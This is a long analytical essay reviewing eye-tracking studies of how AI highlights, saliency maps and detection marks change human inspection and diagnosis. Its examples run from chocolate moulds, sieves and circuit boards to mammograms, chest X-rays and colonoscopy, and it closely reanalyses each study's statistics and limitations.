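Müller and colleagues conclude that highlights can discourage people from investing effort in their own analysis. This is right in a limited sense, because people with a misplaced box spent about 40% less time on the rest of the mould than people without one, in both experiments. But they did check the box. They discarded fewer than one in ten of the intact moulds that the system flagged, whereas with blind trust they would have discarded nearly every one. Blind trust would, however, have produced a perfect score on misplaced highlights, because the system's verdict was right in all of those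 trials.

Participants in the chocolate task weren't necessarily being unreasonable. If software labels a photograph "dog" but highlights the grass, people can see the dog and will blame the highlight rather than doubt the label. Participants may not have realised that a correct verdict can also come with a wrong highlight when they inspect chocolate. Or they may have understood this and still used the box as a quick test of the verdict, because checking 80 bars for a small crack takes much longer than spotting a dog. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they took an empty box to mean.

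Participants also varied widely in how long they searched. For the misplaced highlights, the researchers counted an "okay" as unjustified if the participant had not looked at the mould outside the highlighted area, and a "faulty" as unjustified if the participant had not looked at the fault. Unjustified decisions were rare in the first experiment and more common in the second, but most participants still had some evidence for most of their decisions. The test was lenient, since a single fixation outside the highlighted area was enough to justify an "okay".

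Participants' search times ranged continuously from a few people who hardly searched to a few who searched extensively. In the second experiment, error rates for misplaced highlights covered almost the whole possible range, and the people who most often passed the mould tended to answer quickly. There was no separate group of careless inspectors whom a factory could pick out and retrain.

### Saliency maps for textile fibres

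Saliency maps can also highlight parts of a sensor record instead of areas of an image. In *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025) tested such maps on a maintenance task from textile fibre production. The factory pushes liquid viscose through parallel sieves to remove impurities, then flushes the sieves to clean them. One aim of the wider project with the Austrian fibre maker Lenzing was to predict when a sieve was likely to develop a hole, according to Pro2Future's project description, *REWAI*.

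Ten people made 20 decisions each. All of them saw the model's output and the sensor data it was based on, and one group also saw saliency maps. The researchers tracked the participants' eye movements and compared their choices with experts' choices.

People with maps trusted the model more and looked less at the sensor data. Their decisions seemed to match the experts' somewhat better, and the maps did not slow them down significantly. The researchers ask whether the greater suspicion in the group without maps is desirable. That depends on how often the model was wrong, because suspicion of a model that is nearly always right leads people to reject good advice.

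The reduced attention to the sensor data resembles the reduced search in the chocolate task, but people could look less at the sensor data without trusting the model any more than the other group did. A simpler explanation is that the saliency map gives them one more thing to look at. If they take about as long over each decision as before, time spent on the map leaves less for the rest of the screen.

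A study of ten people can establish very little about any of this. If there were five people in each group, the true difference between the groups would have to be about two standard deviations, a huge effect in psychology, for a standard test to detect it 80% of the time. The test would miss a difference of one standard deviation in about seven studies out of ten. The 200 decisions don't solve the problem, because twenty decisions by one trusting person mostly provide information about that person.

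The chocolate data show how easily a study with small groups can miss an effect. With misplaced highlights in the second experiment, the standard deviation of individual error rates was 27 points with the box and 18 without. If Müller and colleagues had compared two groups of five people, the standard error of the difference would have been about 15 points, and an effect of 25 points would usually not have been significant. They could detect it because thirty people each worked both with and without the boxes. The fibre study found that maps did not significantly slow people down, but with small groups this is weak evidence that the maps added no time.

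### From the laboratory to a production line

Faults in chocolate moulds are unusually clear-cut because every bar should look the same and any deviation is a fault. The hard part is finding it. This is probably why people rarely judged an intact bar to be faulty when the AI system drew a box on it. On many other production lines, inspectors must also judge whether a visible flaw is bad enough to matter.

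In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll showed participants faulty chocolate bars, half of the time with heatmaps laid over them, and asked whether to keep or discard each bar. The heatmaps had no overall effect, but with them people discarded more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones. These shifts occurred only when people relied entirely on the heatmap instead of inspecting the original image. So a highlight can change what people decide about a fault as well as whether they find it, at least when they don't check the original image.

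The simulated AI system's wrong boxes were also easy to reject. The researchers placed them at random on intact bars, so a glance was enough to see that nothing was there. A real system is more likely to highlight something that resembles a fault, such as a shadow or a smear, which would take longer to dismiss and might convince some inspectors.

Real systems may also misplace highlights more often or less often than the experiments did, where the researchers set the rate at about 18% of correct "faulty" verdicts. Published work on industrial systems gives little basis for estimating the real rate. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that most papers in the field show heatmaps that seem to highlight the right region, without testing whether the highlighted pixels drove the prediction.

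The use of students is probably a smaller problem. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who averaged almost 14 years of experience. Each worker used a real AI system to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a quality score for each board and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defects.

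Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for workers without them, and both groups took about five seconds per board. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved, was 7.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps. When the researchers repeated the task with lay people recruited online, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Lay participants are therefore a reasonable guide to professionals, at least for the benefits of highlights.

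The Siemens workers also overruled 97% of the system's wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86% without them. This is compatible with the harm from misplaced highlights, because those accompany correct predictions. Judging by its accuracy figures, the system was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. Senoner and colleagues did not analyse misplaced highlights separately. They also did not track the workers' eyes, so nobody knows how thoroughly the workers searched the rest of the board.

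The biggest obstacle to applying the chocolate results is the high share of faulty moulds, which made it risky to stop searching at an empty box. A hypothetical line might produce 10,000 moulds, 100 of them faulty. If the AI system flags 90 of the faulty moulds and 5% of the intact ones, and misplaces the box on 9 of those 90, an inspector sees 504 empty boxes, only 9 of them on faulty moulds. An inspector who always stops at an empty box misses those 9 faults but avoids searching 495 intact moulds. That may be a sensible trade for a cosmetic scratch, but probably not for a hair or a piece of metal.

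However, if the AI system handles the clear cases and passes on only the moulds it is uncertain about, the share of faulty moulds the inspector sees may be close to that in the experiment. The inspector would then have good reason to keep searching after finding an empty box.

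## Mammograms and chest X-rays

Medical images are hard to judge, so AI marks on them can affect what radiologists conclude as well as where they look. Recent eye-tracking studies of breast screening and chest X-rays suggest that radiologists look longer at a cancer or nodule when the software marks it correctly. When the software misses a cancer, radiologists also miss it more often, and the measured changes in gaze look too small to explain this.

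### Breast screening with a very accurate system

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists used Transpara, a commercial system that gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. When they opened an examination, they saw only an overall risk category, based on the highest score. They had to click a button to see the suspicious regions marked.

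Radiologists were more accurate with the AI output. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a radiologist rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the radiologists recalled for further tests, rose from 81.7% to 87.2%. Specificity, the share of healthy women they did not recall, rose from 89.0% to 91.1%.

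Neither of the last two changes was statistically significant, probably in part because individual radiologists' results changed in opposite directions. Gommers's (2026) dissertation, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, contains the full study and gives each radiologist's results. One radiologist recalled 11 more women with cancer but also 12 more healthy women. Another recalled 2 fewer women with cancer and 14 fewer healthy ones.

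Radiologists looked at the region around a cancer for 5.4 seconds with the AI output and 4.4 seconds without it, and their search coverage fell from 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast area when they had the output. Both percentages are low because the large screen showed four images at once and the researchers counted only a circle of 2.5 degrees around each fixation. Average reading time stayed at about 30 seconds.

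The radiologists did not look at the cancers any sooner with AI. The average time to first fixation was 3.4 seconds without AI and 3.8 seconds with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Gommers suggests that the radiologists began with their usual search and clicked for the AI's marks later, which would explain this result. By then they had often already looked at the cancer.

The marks may not be the main reason for the narrower search, because radiologists could see the risk category from the start. Reading time fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds for examinations the system had classified as low-risk, and rose from 36.7 to 47.2 seconds for those in the medium-high category. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers explains that a low score "likely reassured radiologists". The score could have this effect without any marks.

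In the AI session, radiologists' gaze covered 7.5% of the breast before they switched on the marks and 4.7% afterwards. The marks may have concentrated their gaze, but radiologists who had just looked over the breast also had less reason to cover it again. Unaided readings have no moment when marks are switched on, so it is unclear how much coverage would have fallen without them.

#### Which misses the AI output prevented

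The researchers sorted the missed cancers into the search, recognition and decision errors that Kundel and Nodine introduced, with a cut-off of one second instead of 600 milliseconds between the last two. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of readings, out of 900 in each session:

| Type of miss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search error: never looked at the cancer | 21 | 10 |
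| Recognition error: looked for up to a second | 50 | 24 |
| Decision error: looked for longer | 94 | 81 |
| All misses | 165 | 115 |

Search and recognition errors fell by about half, but decision errors fell by only about a seventh. The mix of errors did not change significantly, so this pattern is tentative. Still, nearly four-fifths of the reduction came from recognition and decision errors, in which radiologists do look at the cancer. The AI output seems to have helped mainly by making them re-examine cancers they would have looked at anyway, which also fits the longer dwell time and the unchanged time to first fixation.

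#### Whether the narrower search was safe

Gommers and colleagues call the narrower search more efficient, which is fair for these 150 examinations. Radiologists could safely neglect what the system classified as harmless because the system was almost always right. It put none of the 75 cancers in the low-risk category, and its AUC was 0.99, higher than that of the radiologists who used it.

Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, concluded in an editorial that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation", according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. That is true in hindsight, but radiologists can't know whether the system will be this accurate on their own patients.

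The AI system gave four of the cancers only intermediate scores. Radiologists recalled these women in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 with it. Eight radiologists recalled one of the women without AI, and four did with it. These numbers are far too small to establish an effect, but an intermediate score may have led radiologists to dismiss a cancer that had worried them.

The results for individual radiologists also don't show that covering less is harmful in itself. Four of the twelve recalled fewer women with cancer when they used AI, and three of them were among the four with the largest proportional drops in coverage. But all four who recalled fewer women with cancer also recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. The radiologist whose coverage fell by the most percentage points recalled ten more women with cancer with AI than without it.

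The share of cancers in the experiment was unrealistic, as in the chocolate task. About 0.4% of people in a North American screening population have cancer, according to Wolfe's editorial (reported in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). In practice, most examinations would therefore fall into the categories where the AI output made radiologists faster, and the average reduction in coverage could be larger than in the experiment.

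### Cancers that the system missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, deliberately included many AI errors in their test. Ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Six weeks later, the readers judged the same cases again with marks from a commercial AI system. The system had missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked something on a healthy woman's mammogram in another 14.

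Median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the system missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found five or six of them instead of ten. The readers were experienced, and most of these cancers were visible enough for them to find unaided.

Readers also made slightly fewer fixations on these cases, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. According to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib and colleagues conclude that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led readers to overlook the cancers. The readers probably did search a little less, but the change looks too small to explain such a large loss. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports median reading times of 25 to 34 seconds, depending on the number of marks. Over 30 seconds, the difference in rate is about one fixation per case.

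Many readers may still have seen the cancer but decided it was harmless because the system had not marked it, as Alberdi's team suspected with early mammography software. The lost fixation could instead have usually been the one on the cancer, but that seems less likely. Researchers could test which explanation is right by counting how often readers looked at the cancers they missed. The absolute rates are also hard to interpret. People usually make around three fixations a second, so a rate below 0.5 presumably leaves out many of them.

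Some of the 14 mammograms counted as AI misses may have had marks in the wrong place, because the system marked any region that scored 10 or more out of 100. If so, the fall in sensitivity reflects the effects of both missing and misplaced marks.

#### A second experiment with AI errors

Gommers reports a similar result from a later experiment in which nine Dutch radiologists read another 150 examinations, again half with cancer. Each radiologist read all of them under three conditions, in random order: without AI, with marks on request, and with marks from the start. The published percentages imply that the system scored 9 of the cancers too low to mark and raised false alarms on 39 healthy women.

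The nine radiologists made 81 readings of those 9 cancers in each condition. They recalled the woman in 22 readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks from the start. None of these differences in sensitivity was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But across all 48 cases with AI errors, the AUC fell significantly, from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 and 0.21 in the two AI conditions.

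An AUC below 0.5 means that, even without AI, radiologists usually rated the healthy women as more suspicious than the women with cancer. The researchers had picked cancers that the system rated as harmless and healthy breasts that it rated as suspicious, so the low AUC doesn't reflect radiologists' usual accuracy. Radiologists and the system evidently misjudge some of the same images. On the other 102 cases, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.97 in both AI conditions.

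The British readers' detection rate for the missed cancers could fall by 32 percentage points because they found 71% of them unaided. The Dutch radiologists found only 27% unaided, so their rate could not fall as far.

An earlier experiment also found that wrong AI output made radiologists less accurate. For each mammogram, the researchers gave them a rating on the standard scale of suspicion and a heatmap, both purportedly from an AI system. Experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from almost 80% to less than 20%. We can't tell from these figures whether the rating or the heatmap misled the radiologists.

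#### How often a system would have to be wrong

The loss on missed cancers has to be set against the gain on marked ones. In the first Dutch study, sensitivity for the cancers with the highest scores rose by 6.1 points, from 89.5% to 95.6%. If a system produced that gain on every cancer it marked and the British loss of 32 points on every cancer it missed, the two would balance when:

share missed × 32 = (1 − share missed) × 6.1

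A system that missed more than about 16% of cancers would reduce the number the radiologists found. The calculation mixes two systems and two groups of readers, so the figure is only rough, but it shows that a fairly good system can produce a net benefit despite doing serious harm when it misses a cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with the same specificity (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The trial can't show whether the AI's marks guided anyone's gaze, because it did not record eye movements and the AI system also determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography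 Screening*).

### Why false alarms led to fewer recalls

The British readers became more accurate with AI on the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the system had wrongly marked. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning the typical reader cleared three of these women without AI and five or six with it. If readers simply did what the system suggested, they should have recalled more of these women when using it.

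The scores beside the marks offer one explanation. The system displayed regions with scores as low as 10, so readers may have taken many of the marks to mean that it had detected something probably harmless. In one normal case, the system marked two regions with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman without AI, but only two recalled her with it, AuntMinnie reports. The researchers classified the AI output as a false alarm, although a reader could reasonably have found the scores reassuring. If so, relying on the output would lead to fewer recalls.

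A false mark could also reassure readers about the rest of the image. Without AI, the typical reader recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women, so these mammograms evidently had many areas that looked suspicious. If the system marked one spot but not the one the reader suspected, the reader might check the mark, dismiss it, and then drop the other suspicion because the system had not marked that spot.

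Or the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. This would lower sensitivity and raise specificity at the same time, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found. Signal detection theory allows a rough check. It treats each reader as having an impression of how suspicious a case looks and recalling the patient when that impression exceeds a threshold. If impressions follow a normal distribution, the median figures correspond to these increases in the threshold:

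- for healthy women with false marks, about 0.5 standard deviations
- for cancers the system missed, about 0.8 standard deviations

A general reluctance could therefore explain all of the change on the false alarms and more than half of the change on the missed cancers. Since the session with AI always came second, something other than the AI system might have caused this reluctance. But repetition does not always make radiologists reluctant. The 12 Dutch radiologists also used AI in their later session, and on average they recalled more women with cancer.

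The later Dutch experiment suggests that the scores are the best explanation. Its system displayed marks only for scores of 43 or more, and false alarms did not reassure the radiologists, whose specificity on those cases was 60% without AI and about 57% with it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because different manufacturers' scores may not be comparable and the British cases were harder for unaided readers.

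Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false marks. They found that fixations on these cases were shorter with AI, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, and interpret this as a more superficial look at the marks. But readers could equally have needed less time to recognise a harmless spot once the system had pointed to it, and a 4% difference can't show which explanation is right.

According to Hall, correct AI output did not alter fixation behaviour in the British study. This is compatible with the longer dwell times on cancers in the Dutch study, because readers can spend an extra second on a cancer and a second less elsewhere without changing the number or average length of their fixations.

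### Boxes on chest X-rays

Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of them with a single lung nodule or mass. The researchers made the boxes themselves, displayed them from the start, and told the radiologists that they came from an AI system with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. For false boxes on healthy lungs, a radiologist chose structures that people often mistake for nodules, such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows, which made these errors much more convincing than the red boxes on smooth chocolate.

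All three radiologists first read the images with boxes, then without them at least two weeks later. The table shows how many images each radiologist got right, first without boxes and then with them.

| Image | Number | Radiologist 1 (11 years) | Radiologist 2 (5 years) | Radiologist 3 (1 year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule, correct box | 96 | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Nodule, no box | 12 | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
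| Nodule, misplaced box | 12 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| Healthy, false box | 12 | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| Healthy, no box | 48 | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |
| All images | 180 | 138 → 143 | 133 → 146 | 130 → 147 |

The table's figures for misplaced boxes come from subtracting the results for the other two groups of nodules from each radiologist's total sensitivity. The published row for misplaced boxes contains percentages that are impossible for 12 images, such as 79.2%, which would be 9.5 images. Its percentages match the results for missing boxes and false boxes combined.

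Radiologist 2 almost always followed the boxes, missing 10 of the 12 nodules that had no box and all 12 that had a box in the wrong place, and reporting a nodule in 10 of the 12 healthy images with a false box. Even so, this radiologist's total score rose by 13 images, to 146 out of 180. Someone who always followed the boxes would have scored 144. Radiologist 1, who resisted most of the errors, gained less in total score from the boxes.

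The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unboxed nodules in the session with boxes than in the one without. So not every radiologist here showed the effect that AI misses had in mammography, although 12 images and three people are too few for firm conclusions. The researchers had told the radiologists that the system would miss one nodule in five, which may have helped.

The gaze results come only from the 96 images with a correct box, excluding those with poor tracking. With boxes, the radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image overall. Their coverage of the lungs rose by 10.5 percentage points. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the nodule fast and then verifying it thoroughly.

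Radiologist 2 fits that description least. With boxes, this radiologist typically spent 5.2 seconds on an image and covered 53% of the lungs, while the other two spent 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74% and 86%. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest without boxes, at 4.4 seconds. A habit of searching quickly may make someone depend more on the boxes, but the published gaze results for the wrong boxes are not detailed enough to test this.

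### Narrower search in one task, wider in the other

AI output seemed to narrow radiologists' search of mammograms and widen their search of chest X-rays, but the order of the sessions could have produced both results even if AI had no effect. The mammogram radiologists worked first without AI and later with it, while the chest radiologists did the opposite. In both studies, coverage was lower in the later session, as expected if people search familiar images less thoroughly. The 12 mammogram radiologists had already read the same examinations three times before they saw them with AI.

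There are signs of such an effect in the chest data. Radiologist 1 wrongly reported nodules in 13 healthy images during the first session but only three during the second, though none of these images had a box to prompt the report. This radiologist may have looked harder and been more suspicious in the first session, but working with an unreliable system could also have made anyone more wary.

Poor tracking may have exaggerated the chest result further. For two of the three radiologists, the eye tracker lost more data in the session without boxes. Missing samples make coverage look lower than it was, and the researchers kept any image with more than half of its gaze samples recorded. Lost data can't fully explain the result, because tracking was good in both sessions for Radiologist 3, whose typical coverage was still 74% with boxes and 62% without.

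Other findings are harder to attribute to the order of the sessions. The chest radiologists found nodules faster in the first session, when they had the boxes, although familiarity should have made them faster in the second. The boxes therefore almost certainly guided their first search. In mammography, radiologists looked at each cancer for longer when they had AI, although familiarity should have shortened that time.

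If the contrast in coverage is real, time probably explains much of it. The chest radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer with boxes and spent only 1.3 of those seconds on the nodule, which left 3.6 seconds for looking elsewhere. The mammogram radiologists took about as long as before, so spending an extra second on a cancer left them less time for the rest of the image. They typically read around 11,000 screening examinations a year and may have a settled pace, with or without AI.

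The studies also averaged over different kinds of image. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed only X-rays that had a nodule and a correct box. Gommers and colleagues measured coverage across all 150 examinations, including 47 healthy ones in the low-risk category, where radiologists sped up with AI. In the medium-high category, radiologists took over ten seconds longer with AI, which is much closer to how the chest radiologists behaved. Comparing only suspicious images might show a smaller difference, although coverage also fell in at least one examination with a very high score.

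Expectations could also matter, because people may search more widely when they expect the cues to fail, as in the military experiments. The chest radiologists knew that the boxes would often be wrong, which gave them a reason to keep searching after checking one. The mammogram radiologists were not warned of a specific error rate and were using an approved commercial product.

The tasks also differ. Screening mammograms show each breast from two angles, so a radiologist who sees a mark in one view will often look for the same spot in the other. This adds time on the cancer without examining much more of the breast. A chest X-ray may offer only one view, and a radiologist who wonders whether a boxed shadow is a nodule or a rib can compare it with other parts of the lungs. The chest radiologists also had more room to improve their search, since unaided they typically covered half to two-thirds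 of the lungs and missed 21% to 40% of the nodules. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that, in research on lung nodules, wider coverage is associated with more correct detections.

The two studies define "coverage" differently. For mammograms it includes only the areas around fixations, while for chest X-rays it includes everything along the path of the gaze, even where the eye was moving between fixations and took in nothing. A radiologist who repeatedly compares a box with distant parts of the lung will therefore have higher coverage on the chest X-ray measure, although part of the added area received no real inspection.

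Gommers's gaze recordings could settle some of this. The nine radiologists in the later mammography experiment read under the different conditions in random order, which controlled for familiarity, and their cases included many AI errors.

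## Finding polyps in the colon

During a colonoscopy the picture moves, and a polyp may be on the screen for only a few seconds, whereas a radiologist can go back to any part of a mammogram. In experiments with recorded video, boxes around suspected polyps changed where people looked but did not always help them find polyps faster. In virtual fly-throughs of the colon, people had looked at nearly all the polyps they missed.

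### Searching while steering

Polyps are growths on the lining of the bowel. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so endoscopists look for them and cut them out. The endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and does most of the searching while slowly pulling it back. Detection software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything it classifies as a polyp. The box disappears when the polyp leaves the picture. Other boxes appear for less than a second over a fold or a bubble.

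The endoscopist also controls what the picture shows, and the software can't draw a box around a polyp hidden behind a fold. Search coverage therefore depends on how much of the bowel lining the camera shows and how much of the picture the endoscopist's gaze passes over, but an eye tracker measures only the gaze.

Plumb, Phillips and colleagues found that people who moved faster through computer-generated views of the colon saw less of its surface and identified fewer polyps (*Increasing navigation speed at endoluminal CT colonography reduces colonic visualization*).

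### Boxes that made people no faster

For *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 10 novices and 11 experienced participants. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained none, but GI Genius, a commercial system (March 2020 version), had drawn false boxes on them. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

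Everyone watched all the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes and once without. Some participants had the boxes in the first session and others in the second, so familiarity is less likely to explain the results than in the mammography and chest X-ray studies. The table gives medians.

| Measure | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the polyp's appearance to the button press | 2.97 s | 2.90 s |
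| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| False identifications | 4 | 6 |
| Eye travel, all videos | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Eye travel, videos without a polyp | 369 cm | 330 cm |

The software needed a median of 1.16 seconds to draw its first box around a polyp. A box was therefore typically on screen well over a second before people pressed the button, but it had no detectable effect on when they pressed it. Troya and colleagues suggest that people lost time because they had to check every box, including the false ones.

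The button press doesn't show when the participant's gaze reached the polyp. If a box drew the eye there half a second sooner, but the participant then spent half a second longer checking, the reaction time would stay the same. The comparison with the software is also slightly unfair to people, because their times include deciding and pressing the button.

The boxes had little chance to prevent misses, because participants found 16 of the 17 polyps without them. They had more room to help participants find polyps faster. Four of the five polyps that took the software longest were also among the five that took unaided participants longest. But the software boxed its five slowest polyps within about 3 to 6 seconds, while participants' median times for their five slowest ranged from about 6 to 19 seconds.

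#### More false identifications

Boxes made both novices and experienced participants more likely to mistake normal bowel lining for a polyp, but participants typically did not believe every box. Someone who did would have reported a polyp in all 12 videos that had none. The typical participant made six false identifications, and might have made four of those without the boxes.

In a real colonoscopy, an endoscopist who suspects a polyp can move the camera closer and rinse the spot before deciding. Some of these false identifications would therefore delay the procedure by a few seconds rather than lead to an unnecessary removal.

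#### Shorter eye travel

Participants' eyes travelled 6.5% less across all the videos when the software showed boxes, and 11% less in the videos without a polyp. Troya and colleagues think participants held their gaze steadier because they were waiting for a box to appear. That would be a drawback, since a person who waits for boxes won't find polyps the software misses.

But a false box can also shorten eye travel because people stop to inspect it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring eye travel before the first box appears in each video. If people were waiting for boxes, their eyes should already have been moving less.

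The distance the eyes travel is also a poor measure of how much of the picture a person searches. Someone who keeps glancing back and forth between two folds moves their eyes a long way but looks at little of the picture. Without boxes, the experienced participants' eyes travelled slightly less than the novices' (248 cm against 256 cm), so a shorter path doesn't necessarily mean a worse search.

Where people look may matter more than how far their eyes travel. Troya and colleagues cite earlier research in which endoscopists who looked more at a U-shaped area along the bottom of the screen found more polyps. They worry that trainees who learn with boxes may never develop this habit. Their own illustration of where people looked covers only one novice and one experienced participant watching a single video, too little to show whether boxes draw the gaze away from that area.

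### Why 44% does not prove neglect

Participants looked at the false boxes for about 44% of the time the boxes were on the screen. A person who checks a box properly can easily produce the same figure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that participants ignored the boxes more than half the time. For example, if a false box stays up for 2.5 seconds, a participant might look at it for 1.1 seconds (44% of the time), recognise a fold and go back to searching.

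The figure was lowest for the shortest boxes:

| Time the false box was shown | Share of that time spent looking at it |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 25% |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 51% |
| Over 3 seconds | 48% |

The eye takes about 0.2 seconds to start moving towards something new, so an operator can look at a box that lasts 0.4 seconds for no more than half that time. Troya and colleagues suggest that developers might suppress such brief boxes.

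A 44% share is also high for a small part of the picture. If a box filled 5% of the picture, for example, the gaze ratio would be almost 9, compared with 1 for random looking.

Experienced participants spent less time on the false boxes than novices did (43% versus 50%). They may have been less careful, or they may have needed less time to recognise normal tissue.

The 44% is also an average, and it would be the same if some people watched each box almost continuously and others never looked at it. The share of boxes that got no look at all would be a better measure. A comparison with how long people looked at the same spots without boxes, as in the chocolate experiments, would be better still.

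### Polyps that readers looked at and dismissed

CT colonography produces a similar moving picture without a camera in the bowel. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the colon from a CT scan, and the reader watches a fly-through of the inside. British researchers recorded 15 fly-throughs, each with one polyp, and made versions of each with and without a detection mark. An eye tracker recorded where 42 readers looked. The eye follows a polyp as it moves across the screen, so the researchers counted these pursuits instead of fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot.

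AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that readers first looked at the polyp after a median of 0.48 seconds with CAD marks and 0.58 seconds without. Their gaze was on the polyp immediately in 27–29% of viewings with marks, compared with 12–16% without. Readers also clicked on polyps sooner with marks, and identified 87% of them, compared with 74% without.

The marks drew readers' eyes to the polyp only a tenth of a second sooner, whereas boxes on chest X-rays drew readers' eyes to nodules 1.3 seconds sooner. Readers of the fly-throughs had less to gain because they already looked at the polyp quickly without marks. A difference that small would also be easy to miss in the button presses that Troya and colleagues recorded.

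#### Where the additional detections came from

The radiologist Andrew Plumb led a further analysis of the polyps that readers missed. It appears to use the same recordings, since it also had 42 readers and 30 videos. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Rads Should Rely on Decision-Making, Not Detection, Skills*, readers had looked at the polyp in 97% of the cases where they failed to report it. In another experiment, reported in *Tracking eye gaze during interpretation of endoluminal three-dimensional CT colonography* (2014), readers' eyes also followed the polyp in most cases, 760 of 787 observations.

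Marks could therefore have prevented few misses just by showing readers where to look. Readers would miss 26 polyps in 100 viewings without marks and 13 in 100 viewings with them, or 39 in total. They would never have looked at about 3% of these, or roughly one polyp. So even if the marks prevented every such miss, that would explain only about one of the 13 additional detections. The marks must have helped mainly by making readers take a polyp seriously once they saw it, perhaps because the mark was evidence that the bump mattered. The AI output in the Dutch mammography study seems to have helped in a similar way.

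Even so, readers with marks failed to identify 13% of the polyps. Plumb's team classed a polyp as difficult if readers looked at it and wrongly dismissed it more than 15% of the time. Difficult polyps averaged 5.4 mm, compared with 8.2 mm for the easier ones. Readers looked at difficult polyps for 29% of the time the polyps were on the screen and at easier ones for 42.6%, whether or not there were marks.

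Health Imaging's *Radiologists give small polyps only cursory glances, leading to lots of false-negatives* reports that the researchers found readers' inspections "too cursory to allow correct characterization". The short looks may have caused the dismissals, but they could also be a result of them, since a reader who decides after half a second that a small bump is harmless has no reason to keep looking at it. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to make some readers look for longer and see whether they changed their minds.

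The 44% for false boxes is about the same share of time that readers of the fly-throughs spent on polyps they easily recognised. The screens and tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a share of this size doesn't necessarily mean neglect.

#### What the marks might cost

The fly-throughs can't show what happens when software misses a polyp, because each contained a single polyp and the marked version highlighted it. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope that readers who pay too much attention to the marks could miss polyps without one. Inexperienced readers may be at risk of this, because the marks held their gaze for longer. The marks also drew readers' attention before the polyp was visible. A false mark could likewise draw their attention while a real polyp passed elsewhere on the screen.

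### From recorded videos to live procedures

Participants in all these experiments watched recordings and did not steer an endoscope. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* that real endoscopists have to navigate and look for polyps at the same time.

Steering could make boxes more useful, because an endoscopist who is concentrating on getting around a bend may not notice a polyp at the edge of the screen. But it could also make speed less important, because the endoscopist can stop or go back. Boxes may also influence the steering, since an endoscopist who turns the camera towards every box will see more of the lining around the boxes and perhaps less of the rest.

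Results from patients suggest that the short videos left out something important. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, describes a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the adenoma detection rate (the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma) by 20% in relative terms and reduced the adenoma miss rate by 55%. Most of the additional finds were very small, and endoscopists also removed more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless.

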